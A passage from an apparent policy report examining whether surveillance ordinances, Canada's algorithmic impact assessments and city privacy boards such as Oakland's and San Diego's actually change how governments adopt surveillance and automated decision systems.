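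### San Francisco and New Orleans change their rules

Voters can also choose to reduce review. In 2019 San Francisco passed one of the country's stricter ordinances and became the first city to ban police from using facial recognition. In March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which lets police start using most new surveillance technology without approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The police have a year to submit a policy, and can keep using the technology after that unless the board rejects the policy.

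Proposition E lets police use a tool if the board does nothing, which the old rule prohibited. A board too busy to look closely at a tool will therefore allow it, and members will find it harder to reject equipment that officers already rely on and the city has paid for.

It is hard to call this undemocratic, because the question was on the ballot and voters could hear arguments on both sides. But they chose how the city would later decide on particular tools without knowing which tools the police would buy. Friedman and Ponomarenko could accept the vote as public authorization for the new process and still want a hearing on each new technology.

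New Orleans had a weaker law from the start. Council members first considered an ordinance that would have required approval and reports for all surveillance technology but, according to DeGroff and Cahn, the council cut those provisions before passing the law in December 2020. The final law mainly banned four kinds of technology, including facial recognition and predictive policing, but let police use facial recognition results they received from someone else. In 2022 the council loosened the ban, allowing police to request facial recognition searches for suspects in violent crimes.

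In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years. The nonprofit Project NOLA ran the cameras and the software, which compared the faces of people on the street with a list of wanted suspects and notified officers when it found a match. This was very different from requesting a search on one suspect's photograph.

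DeGroff and Cahn had warned in 2021 that private facial recognition could undermine the bans, because businesses and residents could run searches and pass the results to police. New Orleans didn't need to buy anything to get the alerts, so a law that applied only to purchases would not have covered them. An ordinance covering any use of surveillance technology, including another organization's technology, might have forced the police to ask the council first. It would have worked only if officers had recognized that they needed to report the alerts, or if someone else had found out about them.

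### Did publicity do the work?

Cities without these ordinances also limit surveillance when enough people get angry. Seattle's mayor ended the drone program before the city had an ordinance, and Oakland's council restricted the Domain Awareness Center four years before it passed one. Residents' complaints about Flock, the vendor of Denver's license-plate readers, led the city to negotiate new limits on the readers and eventually change vendors.

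Oklahoma City's council voted 5 to 3 in August 2026 to renew its contract with Flock. *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026) reports that many residents asked the council to cancel the contract and that no resident spoke in favor of Flock. The city had renewed the contract before, but this time the council added strict rules on how police could use the data. Oklahoma City isn't on the 2020 and 2021 lists of cities with surveillance ordinances, yet its council debated the contract publicly, voted and changed the terms, which is most of what an ordinance requires.

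The timing suggests that publicity was responsible. The council had let earlier renewals through without such rules, and by 2026 the news about immigration searches had made Flock controversial nationally. If that news also led cities with ordinances to tighten their rules, the ordinances were not solely responsible.

Publicity is an unreliable way to oversee a police department, however. Reporters have to discover a tool and readers have to care about it, and a robot dog makes a better story than a change to a database. Public attention also fades. New York's police gave up their robot dog in April 2021 after a public outcry, but two years later they put a robot dog called Digidog into service. The POST Act didn't prevent that either, but it gave the inspector general a reason to examine the robot after the protests had ended.

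Publicity and ordinances can also work together. Cambridge's ordinance made departments publish a report, which gave council members something to question. Detroit's residents could show that the city had broken a rule because it set a deadline. Campaigners in other cities might have had to spend months on records requests to get as far.

Simple comparisons between cities can also mislead because places that pass ordinances tend to have active civil liberties groups and residents who already worry about the police. Madison and New York passed theirs after the protests over George Floyd's murder. Those protests could explain both the ordinances and the restrictions on surveillance, so the two cities might have restricted it anyway.

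### Atlanta's new ordinance

Atlanta's council unanimously passed an ordinance in December 2026, also amid controversy over Flock, which is based in the city. The city will sort its surveillance technology into three tiers, according to *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation* (Abusaid, 2026). Tools that pose a greater threat to civil liberties will get more oversight, as will any surveillance purchase above $100,000. A seven-member panel will meet monthly to review the rankings and recommend changes to the city's policies.

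The tiers could avoid the problem Cambridge had with TweetDeck, because staff won't have to treat a harmless program like a network of cameras. The cost threshold is more questionable. It could catch large purchases ranked too low, but a cheap tool will get extra attention only if the city ranks it correctly, and facial recognition software can cost much less than $100,000.

The ordinance's sponsor, Jason Dozier, called it "a first step" and said that Atlanta had no protections beforehand. The city didn't have a list of the surveillance tools its police used. If the ordinance produces an accurate list, residents and council members will have information they could not easily have found before.

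Some experts and critics say the ordinance doesn't go far enough, and several of the council members who voted for it agreed. According to Abusaid, the panel's job is to make recommendations, so its influence depends largely on what happens if the police ignore them. New York's police ignored many of their inspector general's recommendations until the council changed the law. Another Atlanta council member, Kelsea Bond, had "mixed feelings" for a different reason, saying that the ordinance accepted that the city would keep expanding mass surveillance. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition makes a similar objection, but Bond still voted for the ordinance, which passed unanimously.

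Police misuse will be an early test. The department audited 115,578 searches of Flock data from 2026 and flagged about 79 for further review, roughly one in 1,460. The mayor said fewer officers were suspected of misuse than people had expected. Because these accounts come from the police department and the mayor, a review panel would be more useful if it could examine a sample of the searches itself, including some the audit didn't flag, to estimate how many improper searches the audit missed.

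### What would settle the question

Flock is unusually well suited to this research because thousands of communities bought much the same product from it. Researchers could compare cities that passed an ordinance with cities such as Hartford and Miami Beach, where a proposed ordinance stalled. Both groups had residents who wanted more oversight, so this comparison would be fairer than one with a city where nobody had raised the subject.

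For each city, researchers would compare the police's first draft of the policy with the final version, recording the number of cameras, how long the police could keep the data, and whether outside agencies could search it. Differences between the two versions are the clearest sign that the review changed something. Researchers would also need search logs to see whether officers followed the policy, because a thirty-day limit on keeping data does little if police copy the records elsewhere.

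Comparing cities before and after May 2025, when national reporting about immigration searches began, could separate the effect of ordinances from the effect of publicity. If cities with ordinances already kept data for less time and shared it with fewer agencies before then, the reporting can't explain the difference. If their contracts were similar to other cities' until then, and both groups later tightened their rules at about the same rate, publicity probably caused most of the change.

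There are only a few dozen of these laws, and they differ so much that an average could hide the effect of the strong ones. Researchers should therefore compare ordinances with and without a right to sue, or with narrow and broad emergency exceptions. They should also measure the number of cameras separately from storage periods, because ordinances might shorten storage periods without reducing the number of cameras. That result would satisfy many reformers, but it would also support abolitionists' criticism of these laws.

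## Whether mandatory impact assessments change government systems

Laws that require algorithmic impact assessments usually don't call for a council vote, as surveillance ordinances usually do. Instead, an agency must evaluate an automated decision system's likely effects on people before using it. The agency often does this by filling in a standard form, and sometimes publishes the result. The assessments cover software that surveillance ordinances mostly miss, such as tools that sort visa applications or benefit claims. It is unclear whether agencies change the software because of these assessments or just fill in the form and use the software as planned.

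### How a written assessment is supposed to work

The idea of mandatory impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency planning a highway has to describe the damage it expects and the alternatives it considered, but it can still build the highway. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

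The statement could still change where or how the highway is built. Officials who study a wetland early may pick another route before they have spent money on the first one. Residents can read a draft, object, and sue if the agency left something out. Agencies also have a reason to redesign a project, because they can skip the full statement if they reduce the expected damage enough.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a version of impact assessment for government software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) recommended that agencies tell the public about a system before acquiring it, assess its effects, and let outside researchers examine it. The public would comment, and people could challenge an agency that did the assessment badly. Software purchases would therefore have gone through much of the process that notice-and-comment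 rulemaking requires for regulations.

Selbst (2021) is more cautious in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Selbst writes mainly about companies, and points out that only the people building a system know enough to assess it, so the law has to rely on their cooperation. Fear of lawsuits and desire for profit will discourage them from looking hard for problems. But Selbst thinks even a half-hearted assessment leaves a record of what the builders tested and decided, which lawmakers can learn from later. Over time, doing assessments may also change what engineers consider normal practice.

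Government agencies don't need to make a profit, but they buy from companies that do. Officials also have reasons to avoid writing down problems that a reporter or judge might later read about.

An assessment can also measure the wrong things. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that the people who design an assessment decide what counts as an "impact", and that these impacts may differ from the harms people experience. An agency could therefore answer every question honestly and still miss what bothers the public most.

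There is some evidence that filling in an impact assessment form changes how people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing forms, including Canada's, for an imaginary AI product. Some changed their views of the product's risks. But they did not have to work within a budget, meet a deadline or answer to a boss who wanted the product launched.

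Older kinds of government assessment give less reason for optimism. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on assessments of regulations, environmental plans and health policies. Officials in several European countries tended to start assessments late and often did the minimum. An official who begins the assessment after choosing a policy has little room to consider alternatives.

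### One privacy law, two agencies

The US E-Government Act of 2002 shows how much the effect of mandatory assessments depends on the agency. It requires federal agencies to assess privacy risks before they develop or buy technology that handles information about identifiable people. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments applied this requirement to radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses chips that a machine can read from a distance.

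The State Department wanted to put chips in passports. Critics warned that a stranger with a reader might be able to pick out Americans in a crowd or copy their details. The department's privacy assessment was brief and did little to address these risks. The Department of Homeland Security examined privacy risks much more thoroughly when it planned to put chips in the entry forms that some foreign visitors carried. Its chips would hold a number that was meaningless without access to a secure government database.

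Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to the people involved. Congress had required Homeland Security to have a chief privacy officer, who built an expert staff. The visitor program had its own privacy specialists, who worked alongside its managers, and an outside advisory committee gave privacy experts another chance to raise objections. The State Department had nothing comparable, so its assessment was mostly paperwork.

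The State Department proposed the passport as a regulation and received 2,335 public comments, 98.5 percent of them negative. It eventually made the passports safer by adding material to the cover that blocks electronic readers and a feature that keeps the chip locked until an official scans the printed page. The impact assessment was supposed to prompt such changes, but in this case public comment did.

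Two cases can't prove that expert staff caused the difference. Homeland Security was a new department under intense scrutiny and might have been careful with this program anyway. But the comparison is a good reason to ask who fills in an assessment and whether anyone in the agency can make them take it seriously.

### Canada's directive

Canada has the most developed impact assessment requirement for government software, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. Parliament didn't vote on the directive because it is an administrative policy of the Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet.

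The directive applies to federal systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as who gets a benefit, who may enter Canada or whom the public service hires. It covers simple rules-based software as well as machine learning, but only systems that a department developed or bought after April 1, 2020. It doesn't bind provinces or cities.

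The senior official in charge of the program, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. The department should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but it only has to publish the final version.

When a Canadian department buys a system, it must publish the assessment before using the system, but it may have signed the contract long before then. AI Now had wanted public notice before the purchase. By the time someone reads the assessment and objects, the government may have already paid for the software and trained its staff.

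The directive does address one problem Wisconsin had with COMPAS. A department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires this, and the right to let outside experts do so. A defendant's lawyer wouldn't automatically get to see how the software used gender, but the government couldn't say that the vendor had refused to disclose this.

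The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires a new assessment after a significant modification. In principle, this covers a vendor's changes to its product after the sale, such as Flock's changes to data sharing, if officials notice them and consider them significant.

### Working out a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the online questionnaire that departments complete. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. Each answer has a point value.

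| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

A department's score is its risk total, less 15 percent if it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

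Suppose a department buys software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. On the impact assessment, the department's answers add up to 90 of 169 possible risk points and 60 of 77 possible mitigation points. The mitigation score is 78 percent, which is too low to earn a deduction, so the risk score stays at 53 percent. That puts the software at Level III.

If the department adds a safeguard worth two points, it has 62 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent, and qualifies for the deduction. The score becomes 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45 percent of 169 and falls in Level II.

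The level matters because it determines what the department has to do. The April 2023 text of the directive set these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected effects | Little or none | Moderate, usually short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
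| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Explanation to anyone refused | Explanation to anyone refused | Explanation to anyone refused |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
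| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the fraud example, two mitigation points would remove the requirements that a person make the final decision and that the deputy head give approval. The same deduction would move any system with a risk total between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

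This could be a strength, because a department that wants to avoid Level III has a reason to add safeguards, just as a highway agency has a reason to avoid a wetland. But the formula doesn't distinguish much between safeguards, so the deduction gives departments little reason to involve the public. Consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still earn 87 percent of the points.

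The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. If officials don't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score. This counts against the department on questions about safeguards, but makes the system look safer on questions about risk. In the first version of the example, a department that couldn't answer questions worth six risk points would score 84, or just under 50 percent, and would avoid Level III.

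Departments are likely to have this problem with software they buy. The questionnaire covers how an algorithm uses protected characteristics such as gender. Wisconsin officials assessing COMPAS would have had to consider how it used gender, which would have been an improvement. But if the vendor hadn't told them, the instructions would have rewarded them for not finding out. Reviewers are supposed to check the answers against the evidence and could catch this, but a system that scores low enough for Level I doesn't get a reviewer.

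The form also does not settle how many errors are acceptable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed having officials rate the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". That would make officials think about mistakes, but they could answer without saying how many wrongful fraud flags they would accept to catch one more case of fraud.

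### What departments published, and when

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that they had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By the directive's third review, in 2022, they had submitted five. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024. Departments have since added more to the Open Government Portal, including an assessment of facial recognition for passports in August 2025.

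It is hard to say how many assessments there should be. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found 409 systems from 42 institutions in the government's first register of AI systems, published in November 2025. Of these, 86 percent were for internal use. The 22 published assessments therefore cover a small part of what the government does with AI. But the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rules, because many of the systems don't make or support decisions about people and so need no assessment, and some are still in development.

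Bitar, Hall and Deshaies suggested in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the count was low because the directive didn't cover older systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the directive. The three worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board's secretariat, but their report didn't represent the government's official view.

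They also found that departments had published some assessments only after the systems were in use. The directive at that time didn't specify when departments should publish assessments or when experts should do their reviews, so a department could have asked for a review after launch. It also didn't require departments to publish the reviews. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive.

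The government fixed several of these problems when it amended the directive in April 2023. Departments now have to publish the assessment, and either the expert review or a summary of it, before the system goes into use. The directive now also covers decisions about the government's own employees, and departments must test the software's underlying model for bias as well as its data.

Departments still choose their own reviewers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks for reviewers with at least five years of relevant experience and recommends using more than one. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review and doing it early enough to fix any problems. It also treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns departments against reviewing each other's systems in turn. But a department can write the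 published summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. It only has to consider publishing a response to the recommendations, so readers may never learn which ones it rejected.

The latest amendments to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in June 2025. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring systems they had built or bought before the change into compliance, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed stronger rules, under which a senior official would approve each assessment and sign a summary stating that the system complied, and the secretariat would publish an annual overview. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software, and act on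 what they learned. People would get a notice even for Level I systems.

The same draft removed the duty to release the government's own source code. The secretariat explained that it no longer required such releases for any other government software. Residents rarely need the code, as Brauneis and Goodman argued, but outside researchers will find some systems harder to check without it.

In its current guidance on the questionnaire, the government tells departments to approve their assessments. A signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a false answer, but it doesn't create an independent check. If the secretariat never penalizes anyone, officials may treat the signature as a formality.

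### Who reads the assessments

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the impact assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by risk. It compares the assessment and a published review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The official documents stressed transparency, fair procedures and limited effects. Applicants on Reddit tried to work out how the immigration department made its decisions, mostly by comparing notes. They also worried a great deal about waiting, which could disrupt work and separate families. The researchers think the assessment didn't adequately capture this harm, a mismatch of the kind Metcalf and colleagues describe.

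Reddit users aren't a representative sample of visa applicants, and people who got a quick approval have little reason to post. The study also doesn't prove that clearer documents wouldn't help. But it suggests that publishing an assessment doesn't by itself tell people what they want to know. Most visa applicants also can't vote in Canadian elections, so even those who understood the system would have little power to change it.

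Another tool used by the immigration department shows how a controversial system can remain outside the assessment process. Since 2018 the department has used Chinook, which condenses visa files so that officers can process them faster. Chinook drew the best-known complaint about software in Canada's visa system, from immigration lawyers who said officers were refusing people with generic reasons. The department replied that Chinook was based on Microsoft Excel, wasn't AI and didn't make decisions. The directive covers any technology that assists an official's judgment, whether or not it counts as AI, but Chinook predates the April 2020 cutoff, so the original rules may not have required an assessment.

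### How other governments compare

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires U.S. federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. A companion memo, M-25-22, directs agencies to include the terms they need in vendor contracts.

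An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements if meeting them would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct important work. The officer has to explain the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. Agencies publish lists of their AI systems but don't have to publish the assessments, so the public can learn that a high-impact system exists without learning what the agency found.

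The number of assessments also depends on how many systems agencies consider risky. A 2023 California law required the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated decision system that state agencies used. The law defined these as systems that help make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about jobs, health care and criminal justice. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, reported in May 2025 that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and found no such systems.

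That result is hard to believe. California's prisons have used COMPAS, and around the end of 2020 the state's unemployment agency used software to help stop payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. Agencies may have reasoned that a system isn't high-risk if an employee makes the final decision. But the law also covers systems that assist human decisions, so this reading would leave out much of what legislators wanted to know about.

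Connecticut made assessment harder to avoid by covering more systems. A 2023 law requires the state to list all the AI systems its agencies use, and since February 2024 an agency has had to assess a system's likely effects before using it. If the agency's head determines that the system would cause unlawful discrimination, the agency can't use it. This goes further than environmental review because a bad enough finding legally bars the system's use, although the agency that wants the system also makes the finding.

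The United Kingdom relies on public disclosure instead. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe a tool, why they use it, who supplied it and what they have done about its risks. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. Publication was also slow in Canada, despite an official requirement.

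Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will create the widest duty. It requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator of the results. Most public bodies also have to put a summary in a public database, but police and immigration authorities use a section the public can't see.

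The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Netherlands is the best place to look for evidence of how such assessments work, since public bodies there have already tried them. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on a set of pilots and found a strong need to share knowledge, for instance when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing would save small towns a lot of work, but a town that copied its neighbor's assessment might also copy the neighbor's answers about what residents would accept.

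### From a finished form to a changed system

An assessment can succeed or fail at several points, and the evidence gets weaker further down this table.

| Result | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agency did the assessment | Canadian departments have completed at least 22 | How many systems should have had one |
| The agency published it | Canada's are public, but some came out after launch | Whether departments have met the 2023 rule on timing |
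| Outsiders read it | Researchers and journalists have | Whether legislators and affected people do |
| The agency changed or dropped the system | Almost none | Records of the system before and after the assessment |

The last row matters most to anyone who hopes assessments can replace a public vote. Bitar and colleagues' review doesn't name a Canadian system that a department changed or abandoned because of an assessment. Such changes may have happened without publicity, and they could include the policy's best results. A department that drops a bad idea after completing the first version of the questionnaire has no system to put into use, so it never has to publish anything.

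Amsterdam dropped a system after evaluating it. The city developed software to decide which welfare applications to investigate, tested it for bias and adjusted it. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which objected to the whole idea. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, describes how the city then tried the software on real applications, found new biases and ended the project in 2023. Officials had written a great deal about fairness beforehand, but the trial changed their minds. An assessment that requires a trial with published results may therefore do more than one that asks officials to predict the effects.

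San José is another test of how a city responds to criticism. Researchers at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute, worked with residents to assess the city's trial of computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that a newspaper ran a front-page story about the trial while it was still under way. If the city had then changed its plans, it would have been hard to tell whether the assessment or the news story was responsible, and the same problem arises with surveillance ordinances.

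Canada could largely answer whether assessments change systems with documents it already has. If departments published both the design-phase and final versions of each questionnaire, along with the date they signed any contract, researchers could see what changed. If the design-phase version let software refuse people and the final version required a human decision, that would be good evidence that the assessment changed the system. If the final version differed only in its wording, the assessment probably had little effect. Interviews would still be necessary, because a department might have planned the change anyway.

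The scoring formula offers another test. If unusually many departments score just above the 80 percent mark for mitigation, the deduction they earn there is probably influencing them. Researchers could then check whether the formula led those departments to add safeguards, such as a working appeals process, or only to raise their scores by answering vague questions generously. Canada publishes the results in machine-readable form, so this would be fairly easy, but a few dozen assessments are too few for a firm conclusion.

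An auditor could find out how many assessments are missing by going through the 409 systems in Canada's register, deciding which ones support decisions about people, and looking for an assessment of each. California's legislature could do the same with the state's software contracts, starting with those for prisons and the unemployment agency. In both audits, someone other than the agencies would need to decide which systems to include.

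## Whether community control boards change outcomes

An agency that assesses its own software has reasons to judge it leniently. A community control board gives some of the assessment to people outside the agency. The boards in Oakland, San Diego and Seattle advise the city council, which makes the decision. The police commissions of Los Angeles and Detroit can set police policy themselves.

There is good evidence that community control boards change the terms on which police use a tool, such as how long they keep its data. There is much less evidence that boards stop purchases, change how officers behave once they have the tool, or reduce harm to residents, such as stops of innocent drivers.

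### What Oakland's commission changed

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center. After restricting the center, the city council set up a temporary citizens' committee to write the center's privacy policy. In January 2016 the council created a permanent nine-member commission, according to The Oaklandside, a local news site. Its members are volunteers, and most of those serving in 2021 worked in privacy or technology.

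Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews new surveillance tools before the city council votes on them. According to the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025), members reviewing a tool's annual report can find that its benefits outweigh its costs, recommend that the city stop using it, or propose changes to its use policy.

At the commission's second meeting, a deputy police chief described in public for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, which it had had since 2006. The commission wrote a policy that required a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. A California law that took effect in 2016 already required a warrant in most cases, so the commission may have added less protection than it appears to have. But residents learned about the devices, and the council got a report on them every year.

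The commission also investigated how Oakland's police had helped with an immigration raid in 2017. It uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, which the council later ended.

Some of the commission's most detailed work concerned illegal dumping. Oakland's public works department wanted cameras that could read license plates to catch people dumping garbage. As Wray reported in *Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust* (2022), the commission recommended allowing the cameras if the department deleted the data after a set number of days and let only its own dumping officers see it. After someone asked what would happen if a camera recorded a murder, the city drew up a list of violent crimes for which the department would have to give its footage to the police.

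These limits have since loosened. The department added 15 cameras in the 2024–25 budget year, bringing the total to 30, while three of its seven jobs for dumping officers were vacant. Because of this shortage, the camera company's technicians began pulling plate and location data from the footage every day. In November 2025 the department brought the commission a revised policy that allowed this, and it still had to explain the change at a public meeting.

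Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission for years and also runs a surveillance reform group, told Wray that police who cooperate "know if we bless it, their life is so much easier". Hofer meant this as a reason for police to be open with the commission. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition could cite it as evidence for its objection that approval processes make surveillance look legitimate.

### The fight over license-plate records

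Oakland's police had 35 license-plate readers mounted on patrol cars in 2021. Their 2016 policy required them to delete scans after six months, but in August 2021 they acknowledged to the commission that they were keeping scans for two years. According to Hofer, their records also showed that they had given the FBI more access than the policy allowed.

Hofer had been asking for records about the readers since 2019. The police told him to file a public-records request, even though he chaired a city commission, and then didn't provide everything he asked for. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to give the commission the missing reports and audits. The police provided reports for 2019 and 2020, and admitted that nobody had done the audits for the three years before that.

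In September 2021 Hofer sued the city, the police and the city attorney's office. He sued as an individual and as head of his nonprofit, under the part of Oakland's ordinance that lets anyone sue the city. He asked a judge to order the police to release the records and destroy scans more than six months old. The Oaklandside reported that two other commissioners had privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest.

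Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, blamed misunderstandings and didn't think departments were trying to thwart the commission. Either way, the commission's members had no lawyer or investigator of their own, and DeVries, the only city employee assigned to help them, had other duties too. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer came to believe that boards like Oakland's can't work without an inspector general who can examine the data directly.

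New York's experience supports that view, because the city's inspector general found gaps in police policies that the police hadn't reported. In Oakland, commissioners could write a good rule about deleting scans, but they depended on the police to tell them whether anyone followed it.

### Oakland votes on Flock

By 2025 Oakland's police were using nearly 300 cameras from Flock Safety. They wanted a new $2.25 million contract that would add movable cameras and let residents and businesses connect their own cameras to the system. In October the commission voted 4 to 2 against the proposal. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that members worried about data sharing and doubted the city could trust the company with sensitive information.

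More than 100 people signed up to speak when the proposal reached a council committee in November, and most opposed it. The committee split 2 to 2, so it did not endorse the contract, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The full council approved it anyway in December, 7 to 1.

The dispute also led two commission members to resign that fall, and one then sued the police, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. Hofer's name was on the commission's September agenda but not its November one, which listed two of the nine seats as vacant.

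Oakland still hadn't signed the Flock contract in August 2026. A local writer who follows the council, interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), had confirmed this with the police. The writer guessed that the police were using Flock under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The movable cameras and private video feeds had not arrived.

Oakland's commission opposed private camera feeds in October 2025. The council rejected its advice, but ten months later the police didn't have the feeds. The writer didn't know why the city hadn't signed, though one theory was that officials were waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. A researcher who looked only at the results might conclude that the commission had succeeded.

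Police kept using their existing cameras, which recorded about 638 million license plates in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day. Oakland's ordinance required the police to report that number, and the commission reviewed the report in June 2026.

### How often the council takes the advice

In 2022 Hofer told Wray that the council had overruled the commission only once, on a minor point about data sharing. Hofer presumably didn't count the plate readers, because the council committee had asked for more information instead of voting the suspension down. DeVries said that the commission had approved almost everything it reviewed, usually with conditions.

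| The commission's advice | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Require warrants and yearly reports for cell-site simulators (2016) | The council adopted the policy |
| Suspend the police's plate readers for two years (2021) | A council committee ordered the police to produce records instead |
| Allow dumping cameras, with limits | The city was using them by March 2022 |
| Reject the new Flock proposal (2025) | The council approved the contract 7 to 1 |

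Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they are the ones that made news. But they suggest that the council accepts conditions much more readily than recommendations to stop.

An overall rate of agreement would hide this difference. Suppose a commission reviews 20 tools, approves 18 with conditions and opposes two. If the council follows the commission's advice on the 18 but also approves the two it opposed, the rate of agreement is still 90 percent.

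Oakland's minutes record motions and members' votes, so a researcher could use them to count how often the city council follows the Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendations. The commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), for example, shows that in April 2026 a member moved to send a police report to the council with a favorable recommendation. The researcher would have to match each recommendation with the council's later vote and count approvals, conditions and refusals separately. It would also help to note which conditions the police had already offered, since the council gives up little by accepting those.

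### San Diego's board says no

San Diego's council created its nine-member Privacy Advisory Board in April 2022, two years after the city shut down an earlier network of streetlight cameras. Its members took their seats in March 2023. A month later the police told the board they wanted new streetlight cameras with license-plate readers.

The board sent the police 111 questions. The police replied that the law barred them from releasing some documents and that they didn't have to answer every question, as Hofer recounted in *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023). In June the board voted unanimously to recommend that the council reject the proposal.

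A draft of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, sets out the objections. The police hadn't said which company would supply the plate readers or shown the board a contract, so members couldn't check who would have access to the data. Two years before the national reporting about Flock, the draft warned that many vendors share data with immigration authorities.

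The draft also questioned where the cameras would go. One council district had the second-fewest crimes in 2022 but would get the third-most cameras. The police said they had considered violent crime and commanding officers' views, but the draft said they hadn't explained what those views were. The police had written some internal procedures but left them out of the use policy, so the board didn't think anyone could enforce them.

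The board's draft recommended rejecting the camera proposals only "as currently written", and said members had offered to help the police fix them but had received no answer. The council approved the cameras in August 2023. It could have sent the proposal back until the police named a vendor, which would have delayed the purchase without ruling it out.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the board unanimously advised the city on the contract and pointed out that it didn't prohibit vendors from sharing data. The police chief, Scott Wahl, has since said that other agencies can't access San Diego's data. The board may have won part of what it wanted, though the police might have insisted on the same protection anyway. Comparing the contract's wording before and after the board's advice would help show whether the board made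 a difference.

### The council narrows the board's work

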